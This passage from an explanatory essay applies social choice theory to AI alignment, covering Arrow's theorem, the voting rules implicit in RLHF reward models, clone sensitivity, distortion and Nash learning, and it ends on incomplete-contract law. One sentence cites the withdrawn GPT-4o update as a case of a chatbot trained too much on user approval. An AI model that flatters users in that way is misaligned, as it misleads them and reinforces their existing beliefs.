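Mishra infers too much from Sen's theorem. Sen proved that some sets of preferences cause a conflict, not that all do. If Leo and Priya each cared only about their own feed, a system could satisfy both. So the theorem doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

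Mishra's own example doesn't produce the conflict either. Two people rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. The other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. The collective ranking "not fascist, complicated, fascist" respects the rights Mishra gives them and is consistent with everything they agree on. Besides, what a chatbot tells the public about a party is hardly a private matter for one person to decide.

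Arrow's theorem gives the argument firmer support, but only if an AI system needs everything that Arrow's conditions demand.

### Ways out and what they cost

Asking a voting rule for less than a complete ranking doesn't help much, even though a self-driving car needs only one manoeuvre. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner or a set of acceptable options. Gibbard studied rules that must avoid cycles of strict preference but may treat ties inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, such rules give power to a group whose members each have a veto. Standard training on human feedback needs a ranking anyway, because the reward model gives every answer a number, and those numbers put the answers in order.

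**Measuring intensity.** Arrow let people submit only rankings because he saw no sensible way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Scores would break the housemates' deadlock:

| | Privacy | Safety | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Chloe | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 12 |

Safety wins. But suppose Ben, with the same feelings, scores cautiously and never goes above five. He gives 0, 5 and 1, safety falls to 15, and privacy wins with 19. Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person feels isn't enough to escape the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people, so somebody has to decide whether Ben's five means as much as Ana's ten.

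In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to defend adding up people's preferences. The theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, a collective preference must be a weighted sum of individual ones, but it doesn't specify the weights.

Grades such as "good" and "poor" require less than numbers do. A rule that ranks options by their median grade can meet all of Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades, but only if people mean the same thing by the grades. If one person's "acceptable" is another's "excellent", a similar impossibility result holds.

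**Restricting the disagreements allowed.** Arrow wanted a rule that could handle any preferences because designers choose the rule before they know what people want. An and Du (2026) object in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such guarantees typically concern the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. If all rankings were equally common, majority cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) would become more likely as the number of voters and options grew, but even a little agreement can make them much rarer.

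The economist Duncan Black identified one helpful pattern in people's rankings in 1948. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then never produces a circle, and the favourite of the voter in the middle wins. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* that rankings identical to the housemates' don't fit this pattern. When three options lie along a line, the middle one is never anyone's last choice, but each of the housemates' three values is somebody's last choice.

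People also gain less from lying when their views can be placed along a line. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate a chatbot's answer out of ten. One thinks it deserves a three, and the other two give it a six. If the developer takes the average, honest ratings give a five, but the critic can lower it to four by reporting a zero. The median is six either way. But this method requires all disagreement to fit on one scale, and a dispute between privacy, safety and convenience may not.

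Deliberation might lead more people to judge the options on the same scale, such as how much risk to accept, even if they still disagree about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues that found this sometimes happens. But deliberation takes time, and whoever frames the discussion can influence which scale people settle on. A chatbot's hundreds of millions of users also can't deliberate for three months as a hundred citizens can, so most of the people affected are left out.

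A developer could pick one person by lottery and do what that person wants. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answer matters only if they are picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this "random dictatorship" can't be manipulated in their model of alignment, and that it follows everyone's wishes when they all agree. However, if 5% of people want a chatbot to endorse a conspiracy theory, it would do so one time in twenty.

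Milder uses of chance make more sense for a chatbot. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answer to a controversial question may be fairer than always giving the same one, because a single answer would leave out some considerations. A criminal court would find it much harder to justify using a lottery to treat two identical defendants differently.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also examine a method that doesn't use chance, in which people vote separately on each two-option choice the system will face. Each vote records only which option someone prefers, not how much the choice matters to them. This makes exaggeration pointless, but it also lets a majority that barely cares outvote a minority with a great deal at stake. The guarantee against lying also depends on the assumption that each person's total benefit is the sum of separate effects from each choice.

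Most social choice theorists give up independence, which is probably the easiest condition to part with. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would require the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot, though it is hard to see why Nader was irrelevant.

Without independence, however, there are many acceptable rules, and they disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, here applied to the same three values:

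| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Privacy | Safety | Convenience |
| 4 | Privacy | Convenience | Safety |
| 9 | Safety | Convenience | Privacy |
| 4 | Convenience | Privacy | Safety |
| 2 | Convenience | Safety | Privacy |

These ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Convenience has only six first choices, so it is eliminated, and privacy then beats safety 12–11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and, if the results form a cycle, discards the narrowest victory. Privacy beats safety 12–11, safety beats convenience 13–10 and convenience beats privacy 15–8, so the rule discards privacy's win and safety comes first. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second,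 and convenience wins with 25 points to safety's 24 and privacy's 20.

Giving up independence also gives power to whoever writes the list of options. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately. If the option with the most first choices wins and the Chinese restaurant's supporters split evenly between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The same split could happen by accident when people vote on a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot can easily produce two that are nearly identical.

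Mishra proposes building separate systems for different groups instead of one system for everyone. Like a similar proposal from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, this works only for systems that barely affect people outside the group. A self-driving car, for example, affects pedestrians who can't choose its settings. Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Each group also has to settle disagreements among its members, and Arrow's theorem applies even to a group of three.

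### A voting system built from the Moral Machine

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, including Rahwan, built a working voting system from the Moral Machine's data on dilemmas for self-driving cars (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). They intended it for crashes that the car has no technical way to avoid and for which the law doesn't dictate an answer. It works in four steps.

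First, the team collected 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They used 23 numbers to describe each outcome, including how many people of each type would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

Second, they built a model of each voter. The model gives each of the 23 numbers a weight and adds up the results, so voter *i*'s score for an outcome *x* is

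score = β<sub>i</sub> · x

where β<sub>i</sub> is the list of that voter's weights. The model allows for some randomness in people's choices. If a voter scores two outcomes equally, it predicts a 50% chance of choosing either, and if one scores a point higher, an 84% chance of choosing that one. The team used the weights that best fitted each voter's answers.

Third, they averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters into a single model of society, because a car would not have time to apply each voter's weights separately.

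Finally, when the car faces a dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score, so removing a losing option never changes the winner.

The system built by Noothigattu and colleagues avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up two of its assumptions, though their paper doesn't discuss the theorem. First, the system uses more than rankings, because it also compares the sizes of different voters' weights. A voter whose choices follow a strict pattern gets larger weights than one who wavers, so the system treats consistency as strength of feeling. Second, it gives up unrestricted domain, because every voter's values have to be a weighted sum. A voter who counts illegal crossing against adults but not against children doesn't fit, because the model gives illegal crossing the same weight whoever is crossing.

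The team proved that, once the average model represents society, a very wide class of voting rules would accept the same winner. They conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters. But that's because averaging has already settled the disagreements, which makes averaging the real voting rule, and it is also a choice. Suppose two voters score swerving one point above staying on course, and a third scores staying on course three points above swerving. The average favours staying on course by a third of a point, although two of the three voters would rather swerve.

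Such reversals seem to be rare in the data. The team compared the average model's decisions with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. This shows that averaging loses little, but the individual models could still describe their voters incorrectly. In a simulation with 20 voters who each gave 30 answers, the method found the right winner only 84.3% of the time, and the Moral Machine's users gave about half as many answers each. The food charity that used WeBuildAI did better with a similar method. Many participants there answered as many as 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

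### Choosing the rule

Conitzer and colleagues treat the theorems as a reason to choose a rule openly. Developers who train on conflicting feedback are already combining preferences, often in a way that nobody can inspect. In one of their proposals, several people would rank the same set of answers, and a stated voting rule would combine their rankings before the reward model learned from them. In another, the developer would predict how a representative sample of people would rate each answer and combine the predictions. That would be cheaper, but predicting what people would say is a weaker basis for consent than asking them.

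They expect an explicit method to be fairer, to overlook less and to be more widely accepted. They don't recommend one rule for everything, because the properties that matter depend on the task. Protection against people voting twice under different names is vital online but unnecessary in a meeting where people raise their hands. Even giving everyone an equal vote is questionable when some raters know much more than others. Their case for social choice theory is convincing but limited, because the theory can show what each rule sacrifices but not which sacrifice the people affected should accept.

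A vote can't settle which rule to use either. Suppose the 23 voters in the earlier example vote on the rule, knowing that instant runoff leads to privacy, ranked pairs to safety and the Borda count to convenience. If they care only about the result, they will rank the rules as they ranked the values. Each of the three rules would then select itself. Somebody has to choose the rule on other grounds, preferably before anyone knows whom it will favour, and answer to the people who lose under it.

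## The voting rule hidden in training on human feedback

When a developer trains a chatbot on human feedback, fitting a single reward model to annotators who disagree applies a voting rule, even though the developer never has to choose one. Under ideal conditions, that rule is the Borda count, one of the three rules that gave different winners when 23 voters ranked privacy, safety and convenience.

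### Disagreement as noise

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that only the gap between two scores affects how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(*y* beats *z*) = σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>)

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. A one-point lead means 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means 88% do.

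Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. Each comparison adds a penalty, called the loss:

loss = log(1 + e<sup>−(r(winner) − r(loser))</sup>)

The loss is 0.13 if the answer the annotator chose is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind. The developer adjusts the scores until the total loss is as small as possible.

The formula assumes that each answer has one true quality, which people perceive with some error. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where an annotator who prefers the wrong sum has made a mistake. But if three people prefer a blunt answer to a personal question and two prefer a gentle one, none of them has to be mistaken, and the formula still treats their disagreement as error.

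### The Borda count

An answer's Borda score, in this setting, is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn answer. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by this score, provided that the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score:

1. When the total loss is at its minimum, a tiny change to r(*y*) leaves it unchanged. By calculus, the average of σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)) over all answers *z* must then equal the average share of people who really prefer *y* to *z*, which is *y*'s Borda score. (A comparison of *y* with itself counts as a tie.)
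2. Let f(*t*) be the average of σ(*t* − r(*z*)) over all *z*. This function is the same for every answer, and it rises whenever *t* rises.
3. Step 1 says that Borda(*y*) = f(r(*y*)). An answer with a higher reward therefore always has a higher Borda score, and the reverse.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had found the equation in step 1 by 1929, while working out how to score tournaments.

The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot asked about abortion, but critics complain that the rule favours bland options, which is a worse fit for requests such as writing a poem.

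A routine step in preparing the data can change the voting rule. Many developers ask several annotators about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote.

### How a near copy changes the winner

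Suppose three annotators prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. The developer then adds B′, a near copy of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | B′ |
| 2 | B | B′ | A |

With two points for a first choice and one for a second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B′ gets 2. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Adding the copy helps B more than A because all five voters rank B above the copy, while only three rank A above it.

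Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these rankings gives A a score of 0, B about 0.3 and B′ about −1.2. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

The next stage of training can magnify this error. In the ideal case, it multiplies the chance of each answer by e<sup>*s* × r</sup>, where *s* sets how strongly the training favours high scores, and then rescales the chances so that they add up to one. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B beforehand and *s* is 10, it will give B about 20 times as often as A afterwards.

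Listing a restaurant's two floors as separate options split its supporters' votes and hurt its chances. But under the Borda count, adding a slightly worse copy of an option helps the original. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the number of copies of an answer in the data may depend more on how the developer sampled answers than on what anyone prefers.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. Their method places answers in a space where similar answers lie close together, and weights each one by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. They prove that with this weighting, adding a near copy of an answer barely changes the scores. In an experiment with neural networks, copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

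The proof assumes that people's preferences change smoothly, so that people split almost evenly between near copies. All five annotators in the example prefer B to B′, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If A takes up half the space and B and B′ a quarter each, B's lead over A shrinks from about 0.3 to 0.1, but B still wins.

Someone also has to decide which answers count as similar. Software that compares wording may classify two medical answers as copies when they differ only in the position of a decimal point, even though that difference could matter more to a patient than anything else in the data.

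### Reversing a unanimous preference

A working reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, so it can't learn a separate score for each answer. It represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and calculates the score from those. The simplest version, a linear reward, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Adjusting a weight to fit one comparison also changes the scores of other answers.

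Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a fitted linear reward can rank one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first. This can happen under Bradley–Terry and a wide family of similar losses, even if the developer knows everyone's complete ranking. Standard voting rules never do this, and neither does Bradley–Terry training when each answer can have its own score.

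Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found a simple case that helps explain the failure. In a numerical version of this case, one annotator judges three answers by warmth and accuracy, giving accuracy twice the weight.

| Answer | Warmth | Accuracy | Annotator's own score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
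| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers Z to Y, but the fitted reward ranks Y above Z. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which is much warmer than the other answers, so a heavy weight on warmth reduces the loss most. The model's total weight is limited, and nearly all of it goes to warmth. The small difference between Y and Z therefore has little influence on the fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy have to impose that limit when there is only one annotator. Disagreement among several annotators has a similar effect, because large weights produce large losses on the comparisons that the model gets wrong.

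More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They restored unanimity for linear rewards by assuming that the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and that the differences compared are all the same size. Even then, the reward could conflict with a consistent majority ranking.

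They also apply the result to training on written principles by treating each principle as a voter. One answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. A developer who replaces annotators with a constitution therefore still has to combine conflicting judgements.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, among those a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. They assume that a linear reward could reproduce each annotator's own ranking, which may not be true. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

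*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) checked how often the problem arises with real rankings. The researchers used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for people debating a topic. Five people had ranked four statements on each question, and the researchers drew 500 questions at a time. The fix they tested uses linear programming, which finds the best solution within a set of linear limits, to look for weights that reverse as few preferences as possible.

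| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Linear programming | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The standard method therefore rarely reversed unanimous preferences, but it overruled more than a fifth of the other majorities. The improvement may look larger than it is because the researchers counted reversals in the same rankings they had used to find the weights. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, a model can partly memorise the rankings, so it might do worse on new statements. When majority preferences form a cycle, someone also has to decide which of them the method will drop.

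Giving the reward model more features to avoid these failures involves a tradeoff, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. With few features, some different answers look identical to the model and must get equal scores. More features let the model score those answers differently, but the data may then contain a cycle of preferences that no scores can fit.

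Suppose three answers form a cycle like the housemates', in which two-thirds of people prefer each answer to the next. To match these choices, each answer would have to score 0.69 points more than the next, and the last 0.69 points more than the first. No set of scores can do that, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero.

In experiments on three sets of real preferences, including sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues often got the best fit with an intermediate number of features. Their analysis also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

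### Lost strength of feeling

Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Suppose we could measure each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the average across everyone its welfare. Now take two groups in which 60% of people always choose answer A and 40% always choose B:

| | Benefit of A to its supporters | Benefit of B to its supporters | Welfare of A | Welfare of B |
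|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second group | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Each answer is worth nothing to the side that prefers the other. A is better for the first group and B is far better for the second, but both groups produce the same comparisons. No method can identify the better answer from these comparisons, however many the developer collects.

People who care a lot may choose more consistently than people who barely care, which would reveal something about how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how much this helps in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They assume that a person's chance of choosing *y* over *z* is σ(β × the difference in benefit), where β measures how decisively people choose. If β is 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and nothing from the other picks the beneficial answer 99% of the time.

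Distortion measures a method's failure as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable welfare to the welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means the method may deliver only a third of the possible welfare.

If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large. The proof uses a population like this one. Suppose β is 5 and one person in five gets a benefit of 1 from a special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets 0.1 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. The minority's strong preference almost exactly balances the majority's weak one, so each answer wins about half of its comparisons with any other. The special answer has a welfare of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, but the comparisons don't show which one is special. A method that guesses among many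 answers will usually get 0.08, two-fifths of the best possible welfare.

The Borda count can do worse. Its distortion is at least about β for large β, and Gölz and colleagues proved that it is at most about β²/4. They warn that the top-ranked model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena may be much less useful on average than another model on the list, because the leaderboard ranks whole chatbots by the same kind of fit.

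Distortion can grow exponentially with β when training includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve an answer C that the original chatbot almost never gives. The scores of the two answers it does give, D and E, then depend mainly on how often people prefer each one to C. A tiny minority that loves E can make it beat C slightly more often than D does, even though nearly everyone would benefit more from D. The penalty keeps the chatbot from switching to C, so it gives E.

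In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, traced this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original chatbot gives. When the two match, a version of the training that limits extreme rewards performs within a constant factor of the best possible method. In a summary for general readers, they describe the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme." Their result is a good reason not to treat the exponential figure as typical. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers that their own chatbot would give.

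### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A developer can also skip the scores and work directly with the share of people who prefer one answer to another. One way to do this is with a maximal lottery, which assigns a probability to each answer. If we draw one answer from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, people will on average prefer the first at least as often as the second.

In the example with the near copy, A beats both B and B′ by majority vote, so the maximal lottery always picks A. In the example with 23 voters, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the lottery picks safety 7 times in 11, privacy 3 times and convenience once. It picks safety most often because safety's only defeat, against privacy, was by a single vote.

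Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to a whole chatbot. Two versions of the chatbot answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates which answer people would prefer. The goal of training is a version that no other version can beat, usually found by having the chatbot play against itself. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

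Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes one comparison, Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion, about β/2. Unlike standard training, it keeps this guarantee regardless of how the developer chose the pairs or how strict the penalty is for moving away from the original chatbot. If β is 5, its distortion is at most about 2.5, while their upper bound for the Borda count is 6.4.

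But Nash learning can't find the special answer in the earlier example, because the comparisons don't contain that information. It also accounts for how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly. If 51% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 49% hate, the lottery always picks it unless another answer beats it. When preferences form a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can, however close they are.

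### Better questions and more than one reward model

Collecting slightly more data from each person can recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues describe recent work showing that two comparisons per person, instead of one, can reveal the mix of preferences in a population if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also work. Timing their choices can work too, because how long someone takes can indicate how strongly they feel.

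The developer then has to decide how to use the information. Suppose one answer gives everyone a benefit of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies the benefits ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer who knows everyone's preferences could maximise the average benefit, maximise it while limiting the harm to any person or group, or do the best for whoever is worst off. Somebody has to choose the goal, though their mathematics can be used to work out what each one requires.

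Another approach preserves the disagreement among annotators by training several reward models. Some researchers sort annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a method that learns a small set of shared reward models and represents each annotator as a weighted mix of them. For example, an annotator's mix might be 70% a model that rewards brevity and 30% one that rewards detail.

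These methods describe people better, but a chatbot still has to choose a response. It could show several answers, look for a consensus, match the user or pick a model at random. If it has to give everyone the same answer, it needs a voting rule again. The choice of groups also matters, because a minority without its own group has its preferences averaged with those of another group.

Tailoring a model to each user avoids putting different people's preferences to a vote, and it suits questions of style. But it risks confirming whatever people already believe, so some researchers want limits on personalisation. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update illustrated the danger of training a chatbot too much on users' approval. Personalisation also does nothing for anyone besides the user.

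### From the theorems to working chatbots

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes training on human feedback as the foundational technique of current alignment, used by all the leading labs, although some researchers have pushed to replace it with methods such as Constitutional AI. The theorems still don't describe any lab's chatbot exactly. Annotators compare only a few answers to each prompt, and the reward model estimates the rest from similar cases. Developers often train the features along with the weights, whereas Ge and colleagues hold the features fixed. Human preferences may also be only one of several signals, as they were for GPT-4o.

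The worst-case figures are the least useful guide to practice. Researchers built those populations to make a method fail, and the figures don't show how often such cases occur. The Borda result is a better guide, because it describes the target of the standard loss when people disagree, and better data brings training closer to that target. The sensitivity to copies also appeared in neural networks, and the reversed majorities appeared in real rankings.

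Outsiders would struggle to tell which rule a particular chatbot follows. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions developers must make, including how many annotators to hire, whether they should represent the public, what instructions they get and whether to average out their disagreements. Developers make these decisions in very different ways, and in their technical reports they often explain their choices only partly or not at all.

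## Incomplete contracts in economics and in law

Even a fair voting rule can only combine people's answers to questions that somebody has asked. Contracts similarly settle only the questions that somebody wrote into them, which is why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an algorithm's objective to a contract. Economists have mostly asked who should decide about the things a contract leaves out, while lawyers have mostly asked what the two parties still owe each other in those cases.

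### A promise to deliver peas

A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. It specifies what the agent will receive for every possible action in every possible situation. With such a contract, the principal could ensure that the agent always gained most by doing what the principal wanted. An incomplete contract leaves at least some situations open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise specifies the goods, quantity, date and price, but the parties probably don't mean that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

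The farmer and the buyer may have left the gap because they didn't think of hurricanes, or because they decided that a storm clause would cost more to negotiate and draft than a $200 sale was worth. Some clauses would also be impossible to enforce. Both parties might be able to taste that the peas are stale, but a judge who hears the case a year later can't check.

People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. A restaurant that buys peas all year might agree on a price for the spring only, and renegotiate once both sides know how good the harvest is. The two sides might instead agree on "a fair price" and leave the amount to an arbitrator, who will have better information by the time of any dispute. One side may also stay silent strategically, as when a farmer who knows that his field floods avoids the subject because the buyer would offer him less if it came up.

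More careful drafting would close some of these gaps, but it wouldn't help a judge to taste last year's peas.

### Ownership and measurable work

In 1983 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart began to ask who has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. They called this the residual control right and argued that owning something means having that right over it. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) explains the idea with the example of a power plant next to a coal mine.

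The plant signs a long contract for coal. It needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but costs more to burn, and the contract doesn't rule it out. Bringing coal from elsewhere is expensive, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Someone who expected this might build the plant in a less convenient place to avoid depending on one mine.

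Buying the mine would solve the problem, because the plant's owner could then order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would have less reason to look for better ways of mining, since her boss could veto her ideas or take part of the gain. Grossman and Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, concluded that control should go to the side whose efforts outside the contract matter more to the joint profit. That profit doesn't count harm to people downwind of the plant, so the best arrangement for the two firms could still be bad for the neighbours.

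Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when a principal can measure only part of an agent's work. If a school paid teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers would spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which the school also wants but can't easily measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though this gives teachers less reason to raise scores.

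### Implied terms and default rules

In Hart's example, the plant and the mine treat the contract's wording as the limit of what they owe each other. Some legal scholars doubted that people who deal with each other for years behave this way. In 1963 Stewart Macaulay reported that businesspeople in Wisconsin often settled disputes without mentioning the contract, because they wanted to keep doing business together. Ian Macneil argued in the 1970s that long relationships bring obligations of their own, whatever the contract says.

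Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that economists and lawyers mean different things by "relational contracts". Economists are mainly interested in how people enforce a promise without a court, for instance by ending a profitable relationship. Lawyers also count guilt and shame as penalties, and they add that law and custom supply some of the obligations. These obligations are called implied terms, and they bind the parties even though the parties never wrote them down.

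Courts supply many implied terms through default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Most defaults are meant to give people what they would probably have chosen. If the farmer fails to deliver, and the market price of the peas has risen to $260, the usual rule lets the buyer recover the $60 difference from the contract price. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, point out that a judge needs to know only the two prices to apply this rule. The common law developed only a small set of such rules, because each had to suit many different trades. According to Schwartz and Scott, legal drafters who later tried to write more of them lacked the local knowledge to do so and supplied broad standards instead.

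Other defaults may be useful because a party dislikes them. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced this idea, the penalty default, in 1989. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) defines it as a rule that fills a gap in a way at least one party doesn't want, so that people will reveal information to avoid it. Suppose the buyer is a caterer who will lose a $10,000 wedding job without the peas. If courts don't make farmers pay for losses they had no reason to expect, the caterer has a reason to mention the wedding, and the farmer can then take more care or charge more. Scholars still disagree about which real rules work this way, if any do.

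### Lady Duff-Gordon's missing promise

Cardozo (1917), in *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, explained why New York's highest court would supply a promise that nobody had written. Lady Duff-Gordon was a fashion designer whose approval helped sell dresses and hats. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements and market her designs for at least a year, in return for half the profits. Wood sued, saying she had endorsed products without his knowledge and kept the money. She replied that there was no contract, because Wood had never promised to do anything.

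Cardozo agreed that the document didn't contain such a promise in so many words. He inferred from the rest of it that Wood had promised to make reasonable efforts:

1. Wood's right was exclusive. If he had done nothing, Lady Duff-Gordon couldn't have sold her endorsements through anyone else, and the court would not assume that she had meant to put herself at his mercy.
2. The document described Wood's business organisation as suited to placing endorsements, which implied that he would use it.
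3. Her only payment was half of whatever his efforts brought in. If he was free to make no effort, the deal made no commercial sense for her.
4. Wood had promised to send monthly accounts and to take out any patents and copyrights he thought necessary. Those promises would have been worthless if he had no duty to sell anything.

Wood had therefore made a promise, and the contract bound Lady Duff-Gordon. Three of the seven judges dissented. Most of Cardozo's reasoning relies on the document, but the presumption against leaving one side at the other's mercy came from earlier cases. The promise he read into the contract was itself incomplete, since another court might have had to decide how much effort was reasonable.

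Courts can also fill gaps by requiring the parties to act in good faith. In Delaware, this duty has two uses, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (2026). It can deal with an event that the parties could not foresee, or stop one of them from abusing its discretion under the contract.

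*Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) shows how narrow the first use is. Johnson & Johnson had bought a maker of surgical robots and promised the maker's shareholders more money if the robots won regulatory approval by a particular route, meant for devices similar to ones already on sale. The regulator then closed that route for the first planned use of one robot and required a more demanding review. According to Potter Anderson's summary, a lower court had used good faith to make Johnson & Johnson pursue the new route. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment because the contract had tied the payments to the original route and left the shareholders to bear the risk of regulatory change, which they could have anticipated even though it had seemed unlikely.

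So Delaware's duty of good faith doesn't help parties who failed to think of a foreseeable event, although that is one of the most common reasons contracts have gaps. Hurricanes are foreseeable, so the farmer would need a different rule, such as the one that excuses a seller when a disaster destroys the particular crop both parties had in mind.

Recent evidence suggests courts could learn more from a contract's wording than scholars had assumed. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and lawyers and law students did only slightly better. Large language models were right nearly nine times in ten. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps are rarer than people suppose, and that courts could treat a model's prediction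 as evidence that either side can contest.

The result supports Cardozo's method of inferring a missing term from the rest of the document. But in the experiment, the parties had agreed on every hidden term, so there was always a right answer to recover. A farmer and a buyer who never discussed hurricanes may not have agreed on anything about them.

### Maskin and Tirole's objection

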